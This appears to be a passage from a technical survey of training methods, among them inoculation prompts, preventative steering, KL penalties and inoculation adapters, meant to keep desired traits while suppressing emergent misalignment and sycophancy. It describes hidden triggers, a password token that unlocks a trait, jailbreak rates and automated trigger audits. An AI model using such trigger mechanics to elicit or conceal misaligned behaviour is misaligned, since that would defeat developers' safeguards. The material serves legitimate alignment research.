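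### The remaining trigger

Stratified inoculation narrows the set of prompts that bring out the undesired trait but deliberately leaves the original instruction as a trigger. That is acceptable for a trait like writing in capitals, but it is a bigger problem for dangerous advice if users can type the instruction themselves.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two remedies. One is dilution, which adds the inoculation prompt to some of the safe examples too, so that the prompt predicts the trait less reliably. Dilution substantially reduced how often the trait appeared under the instruction, though the instruction still triggered it some of the time. Leakage elsewhere barely changed.

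The other remedy uses a rare token, "dziew", as a password. Examples with the undesired trait contain both the instruction and the password, while safe examples contain a wrong password or none, and 30% of the safe examples also contain the instruction. The trained model shows the trait much more with the right password than with any wrong one tested, and a developer can block the right one when the model is in use. The block has to be reliable because, in some settings, the password brought out part of the trait even under a neutral prompt. Someone who can download the weights could remove the block.

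*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the wording of the request with a newly trained token that has no ordinary spelling. It compares this with a method it calls SIP, the abbreviation Dymkiewicz and colleagues use for stratified inoculation. When a user typed the English name of the trait, 12 to 32% of answers were misaligned after SIP and at most 8% with the new token. For Qwen on the extreme-sports data, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%. When the name was absent, leakage was similar for both methods. But OLMo gave historical context in only 15 to 49% of its answers with the new token, compared with about 50% after SIP, so hiding the trigger also reduced the desired trait.

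An invented token doesn't guarantee that misalignment will appear only under the intended instruction either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every test prompt that contained such a token raised misalignment. Prompts that negated the instruction, or replaced the token with English synonyms the models had generated, often raised it too, by amounts that varied widely between training runs. A new token can take on a meaning during training, so a user may be able to trigger misalignment with ordinary words for that meaning.

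## Separating traits by intervening on activations and weights

An inoculation prompt has to use words to elicit the undesired trait, and similar words can sometimes bring the trait back later. Developers can instead intervene on the model's activations, its weights or the training loss. Most of these methods apply only during training.

### Preventative steering

In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced along with persona vectors, the trainer adds the undesired trait's vector to the model's activations only during training. Like an inoculation prompt, the vector makes the model more likely to show the trait during training, so training changes the weights less towards it.

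Suppose, with invented numbers, that fitting the training answers requires the model's sycophancy score to rise by 3. If the vector adds 2.5 during training, changes to the weights add the other 0.5, and only that increase remains when the vector is removed. If the vector adds 4, training changes the weights to subtract 1, and the model ends up less sycophantic than before training.

Chen and Arditi (2025) saw an effect like this second case in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct medical answers, which don't make it more sycophantic or more likely to invent facts. Preventative steering still pushed both traits from their usual low levels to about zero.

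In their main experiment, they trained the same model on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Such training can also teach a model to make up facts, since it assigns low probability to both new and invented facts beforehand. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination vector from the fine-tuned model returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. With preventative steering, accuracy was 79% at the same level of hallucination.

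Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this method with several others. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. Adding an "evil" vector during training cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 96.6% on average. The table shows the medical results along with two harmless tasks, one of which was arithmetic in which the signs for the operations had swapped meanings:

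| Defence during training | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions | Harmful answers, medical questions | Accuracy, swapped arithmetic | Accuracy, school mathematics after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.2% | 29.7% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
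| Selected chat examples mixed in | 1.5% | 52.4% | 36.1% | 91.3% (random chat) |

The group wanted models to keep the narrow habit of giving bad medical advice, which stood in for any unusual behaviour a customer might train. Preventative steering weakened this habit, cutting harmful medical answers from 64.3% to 3.2% in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The steering vector therefore suppresses much of what the data teaches, including the habit the group wanted to keep.

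The method failed in reinforcement learning, which the group tested on a smaller Qwen model that scored 66.3% before training. The model learned nothing, even with the vector at a fifth of the strength in the table. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself. The vector distorts its activations as it writes them, so it may have produced too few good answers for the reward to reinforce.

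The method in the last row of the table did best overall. The group ranked ordinary chat examples by how much lower a probability misaligned models assigned them than the original model did, removed refusals, and added the top-ranked examples to the training data, in an amount equal to 5% of its size. Each figure outside the last column comes from a single run.

Preventative steering can also affect traits that its vector isn't supposed to represent. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data full of invented facts while adding the hallucination vector. At the highest steering strength, the models still scored 70 to 95 out of 100 for inventing facts, but the share of harmful requests they answered on HarmBench, a standard test, fell from 61–91% to 4–22%.

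This looks like an improvement in safety, but part of it may be the reversal of damage from training on invented facts. Without steering, that training greatly weakened refusals, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 61% of the harmful requests, compared with 8% after training on sycophantic data. When the team steered against sycophancy, the changes in refusals were mostly smaller, and their direction varied between tests. Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42 to 59% on one test and didn't change on HarmBench. General knowledge scores barely moved in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the changes in refusals. Much of the trait survived steering, possibly because the team steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer.

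### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method by Casademunt and colleagues, removes the directions that represent the undesired concept from the activations during training, as Nadaf did with a persona subspace. The gradient passes through this step too, so training can't lower the loss by using those directions. The removal stops when training ends.

Finding the directions that represent an undesired concept is difficult. In the original method, researchers compare the model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, extract the main directions of change, and read the texts that activate each one to decide which represent the concept. If every training answer shows two traits, some of the extracted directions will represent the trait that the trainer wants to keep.

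Riché and colleagues avoided this by computing the directions from a model trained only on the undesired trait. They took five candidate directions at each of three layers and had a language model judge which matched the concept. In their tests, the method still did worse on average than inoculation prompts or preventative steering. A likely weakness is that the training answers still show the undesired trait after the directions are ablated, so the weights may learn it by another route that remains when the ablation stops. Preventative steering leaves less of the trait to learn.

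### A penalty on neutral data

A trainer who can't locate the trait inside the model can penalise changes in its behaviour instead. The penalty uses neutral data, meaning ordinary requests and answers that show neither trait:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(Q_i\,\|\,P_i).$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the training examples. At token $i$ of the neutral answers, $Q_i$ is the set of next-token probabilities from the model in training, and $P_i is the set from the original model. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues' persona-preserving regularisation is a related method that applies the penalty under the default prompt.

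In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a small set of safe examples. In one test they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers to protect its behaviour elsewhere. Adding these examples to the training data didn't help. The two best methods were a KL penalty on the examples and direct preference optimisation.

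However, the desired behaviour in this test was to give bad advice only about medicine, so a method that blocked all change on other subjects would get a perfect score.

Such a method fails when the desired trait should spread too. Suppose training takes a model's rate of French on neutral questions from 2% to 90%, and its rate of capitals from 1% to 80%. Treating each trait as a yes-or-no choice, the two divergences are

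$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.02} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.98} \approx 3.2, \qquad 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.01} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.99} \approx 3.2.$$

The penalty applies equally to the French and the capitals, so a $\lambda$ large enough to stop the model from learning one will also stop it from learning the other. Training only a model's last layers has a similar drawback.

Riché and colleagues tested the penalty on nine pairs of traits in which both traits should carry over to new prompts. It performed worst of the existing methods they tried, even though they picked the best of three values of $\lambda$ for each pair.

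The choice of neutral data can make the penalty more selective. In another test, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on conversations about greatest common divisors in which the user was always right and the model always agreed. The model got better at mathematics but also began to agree with wrong answers. They applied the penalty to replies that corrected users about capital cities. Sycophancy would affect those replies but mathematical skill wouldn't, so the penalty could reduce sycophancy without much effect on mathematical skill. This approach was among the more promising methods, although results varied widely across six training runs.

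However, only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject, so a trainer needs some idea of where the undesired trait will appear.

Kaczér and colleagues applied their KL penalty to the training examples themselves, so it counteracts whatever the model learns from them, in proportion to how far that departs from the model's earlier behavior. This explains the score of zero on swapped arithmetic, where every correct answer contradicts what the model learned before. The same penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, so the problem may be confined to tasks that conflict unusually strongly with earlier training.

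### Training objectives and persona drift

A model's persona can change even when the training data contains no undesired trait. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned models on harmless data about mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using six training objectives:

- ordinary supervised fine-tuning;
- direct preference optimisation, with unsafe answers as the rejected ones;
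- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a control token before each prompt, for instance to mark it as safe;
- inoculation prompting, with requests for undesirable behaviours in half the prompts;
- supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty on the training prompts;
- odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO).

ORPO adds a comparison between a good answer $y^+$ and a bad answer $y^-$ to the supervised loss. In the form that the group gives,

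$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\log\sigma\big(\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The second term is large when the bad answer is more probable than the good one.

The group measured persona drift by recording how often each model gave answers typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. Llama-3.1-8B changed little early in training on school mathematics. By 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, it gave these answers clearly more often with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and inoculation prompting. It hardly drifted at any point with ORPO and the KL penalty.

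The failure of inoculation prompting here is unsurprising because the mathematics answers contained none of the behaviours requested in the instructions, so there was no trait to inoculate against. The result is weak evidence of how well the method works on data that does show an undesired trait.

ORPO may have been stable partly because the model learned less. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems and the inoculated model solved 73.5%. ORPO's training data also included unsafe answers, which the supervised fine-tuning data did not, so the objective wasn't the only difference between the two methods.

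A stable persona didn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. Averaged over all lengths of mathematics training, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the KL penalty, 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 6.8% with ORPO. The persona test covers only three dark traits. Scores for toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed fairly level under most objectives.

### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues put the undesired trait into an adapter, which can hold much more than a single vector. Their method has three steps:

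1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the undesired trait. This is the inoculation adapter.
2. Attach it to the model and freeze it, then train a second adapter, the task adapter, on the data that shows both traits.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and release the model with only the task adapter.

With $I$ for the inoculation adapter and $T$ for the task adapter, an adapted layer computes

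$$h = W_0x + B_IA_Ix + B_TA_Tx$$

during the second step and $h = W_0x + B_TA_Tx$ after release. Only $A_T$ and $B_T$ can change in the second step. Since the first adapter already produces the undesired trait, the second has less reason to learn it. The training loss usually started lower with the inoculation adapter attached, as this explanation predicts. The experiment that linked capitals to a love of owls also froze an adapter, but there the aim was to make the model respond to it.

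In one test case, the group had GPT-4.1 translate a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports into French. The desired trait was answering in French, and the undesired one was emergent misalignment. They took 5,000 general questions from UltraChat, had Qwen3-32B rewrite the answers to be blatantly misaligned, and used the results to train an inoculation adapter for Qwen2.5-7B. They then froze that adapter, trained a task adapter on the French sports advice, and removed the inoculation adapter. The resulting model gave fewer misaligned answers than one trained with an inoculation prompt and used French about as much.

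The inoculation adapter was not trained on the sports data. To test whether that matters, the group trained other adapters on rewritten answers to the questions in the task data. These worked no better on average, so a trainer could build one adapter for malice or sycophancy and reuse it on many datasets.

They also checked that the effect depends on the adapter's trait. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both desired and undesired traits, perhaps because the task adapter had learned to rely on its presence. The adapter with the matching trait suppressed the undesired trait much more than either control.

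### Gated adapters

The main drawback of the basic method is that it also weakens the desired trait. In a discussion under the blog post *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, one of the researchers attributes this to conditionalisation. The inoculation adapter is always on while the task adapter learns French, so the French can depend on the internal state the inoculation adapter creates. The French then weakens when that state disappears.

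The group's remedy is a gate that learns to turn the inoculation adapter down where it doesn't help. For the activation $x$ at each token, the gate computes one number between 0 and 1 for each of the adapter's ranks:

$$g(x) = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \Delta(x) = B_I\big(g(x) \odot A_Ix\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one and $\Delta$ is what the adapter adds. Every gate starts half open. The gates learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so that they settle before it has learned much.

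A second version, the complementary-gated adapter, also turns the task adapter down whenever the inoculation adapter is turned up:

$$\Delta(x) = B_I\big(g(x) \odot A_Ix\big) + B_T\big((1-g(x)) \odot A_Tx\big).$$

If a gate is at 0.9, the inoculation adapter works at 90% strength in that rank and the task adapter at 10%. The task adapter then receives a small share of the gradient there, so it learns little from that part of the example. Where the gate is near zero, the task adapter learns almost as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. The first version has one gate for each layer, and the second has one for each adapted weight matrix. The trainer removes all the gates before release.

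### Keeping one trait and suppressing the other

The group compared the three versions with four existing methods on these pairs of traits:

| Desired trait | Undesired trait | Model | Chosen to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence levels | Poetic style | Llama-3.1-8B | Effectiveness |
| Academic sources | Misalignment from medical advice | Llama-3.1-70B | Effectiveness |
| Technical terms | Misalignment from financial advice | OLMo 2 32B | Effectiveness |
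| French | Capitals | Qwen2.5-7B | Hidden triggers |
| French | Misalignment from sports advice | Qwen2.5-7B | Hidden triggers |
| Selling products | Misalignment from sports advice | Qwen3-32B | Hidden triggers |
| French | Writing in a cipher | Llama-3.1-70B | Traits that prompts can't elicit |
| Capitals | Hate speech | Qwen2.5-7B | Traits that prompts can't elicit |
| Capitals | Sycophancy | Gemma 2 27B, base version | Traits that prompts can't elicit |

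Averaged over all nine, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed the undesired trait most but kept less of the desired trait than inoculation prompts or preventative steering did. The gated version kept about as much of the desired trait as preventative steering and suppressed the undesired trait more. The complementary-gated version kept roughly as much of the desired trait as ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and suppressed the undesired trait about as much as preventative steering. No method was best at both, and the adapter versions that kept more of the desired trait suppressed the undesired one less.

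The confidence intervals around these averages are wide because results differ greatly between pairs, so Riché and colleagues don't claim to know how large the advantage over preventative steering or inoculation prompting is. The comparison also has biases in both directions. For the four misalignment pairs, they favored the older methods by reporting the best of three variants of those methods but only the first inoculation adapter they trained. However, they favored the adapters over inoculation prompting by choosing three of the nine pairs because inoculation prompts were likely to fail on them. These results don't yet show which version will suit a new dataset.

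### A cipher that no prompt could elicit

The cipher case tests a skill the model doesn't have. Each letter moves forward in the alphabet by an amount that depends on its position $i$ in the word, counting from zero:

$$c_i = (p_i + k_i) \bmod 26, \qquad k_i = (7+i) \bmod 21,$$

where $p_i$ and $c_i$ are the positions of the original and the encoded letter in the alphabet. In "oui", the "o" moves seven places, the "u" eight and the "i" nine, which gives "vcr". Llama-3.1-70B can't write this way even with the rule in its prompt, so an inoculation prompt that explains the cipher leaves the training answers as surprising as before.

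All 50,000 training examples had answers in French encoded with a cipher. The desired trait was good French, encoded or not, and the undesired trait was the ability to write coherent answers in the cipher. The model still learned the cipher when trained with an inoculation prompt. With each of the three kinds of inoculation adapter, it learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French. Presumably the frozen adapter did the encoding during training, so the task adapter only had to produce the French, which appeared unencoded once the frozen adapter was removed.

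The model was slow to learn to write encoded French. Even after ordinary training on all 50,000 examples, the quality of its output was low, at a little over 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is unclear whether an adapter would work as well against a skill the model had fully mastered.

Prompts failed in the hate speech case because the model refused to produce hate speech, and in the base model because it follows instructions unreliably. Inoculation adapters were among the best methods in both cases, and the only method that reduced the base model's sycophancy. Preventative steering, which also avoids written instructions during training, worked in two of the three cases.

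### Hidden triggers compared with prompts

Unlike an inoculation prompt, an inoculation adapter has no wording for users to imitate, and the developer can keep it private. To see whether this removes hidden triggers, Riché and colleagues tested three of the pairs with system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or concerned the same subject. None of these system prompts asked for the undesired trait.

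After inoculation prompting, all four kinds of prompt brought out undesired traits. The group found no new triggers with the basic inoculation adapter. The gated version had a few weak triggers in the capitals case, and the complementary-gated version had clear ones in two of the three cases, though these were much weaker than those from inoculation prompting. Here too, the versions that kept more of the desired trait suppressed the undesired one less thoroughly.

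The researchers might have overlooked other kinds of trigger, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an automated auditor to search for them. The auditor held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model. The researchers then pooled the 50 most troubling prompts from each model and tried them on all the others. In the two misalignment cases they examined, these prompts didn't make models trained with the basic or gated adapters significantly more misaligned than the original model. The search covered few conversations, so it is only weak evidence that no triggers exist.

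When asked directly, models trained with an inoculation adapter often showed the undesired trait more readily than models trained on clean data. The researchers suspect that any fine-tuning makes models somewhat less likely to refuse. They haven't tested the method in reinforcement learning, where they expect the attached adapter to distort the answers the model tries, as inoculation prompts can. The failure of preventative steering on school mathematics makes this a serious concern.

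### One adapter per personality trait

Adapters can also stay on the finished model as controls. *Persona Cartography* (2026) describes a model's persona by five dimensions from human psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers trained separate adapters to raise or lower each one. A user of these adapters can give each a strength $s_i$ and add them together:

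$$W = W_0 + \sum_i s_i B_iA_i.$$

In six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, raising an adapter's strength mostly moved its trait steadily in one direction. Two adapters together had roughly the sum of their separate effects, so a developer could create a persona by combining existing adapters instead of training a new one. The models kept their capabilities at moderate adapter strengths.

Additive controls aren't necessarily independent, because an adapter can move traits other than its own. *Persona Cartography* reports that agreeableness affected sycophancy and that neuroticism affected how frustrated a model became. Suppose an agreeableness adapter and an extraversion adapter each raise their own trait by 2 points and sycophancy by 0.5. If side effects also add up, using both adapters raises sycophancy by about 1 point. Hunter and colleagues found that other traits typically moved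 about a quarter as far as the trait being trained, so the combined side effects of five adapters could be substantial.

If side effects were additive, a developer could predict them by measuring each adapter once, then choose strengths that cancel the unwanted changes, for example by adding a third adapter that lowers sycophancy by 1. This approach still requires separate training data for each trait. Training on capitalised French produces one adapter for both traits, and scaling it down weakens the French along with the capitals.
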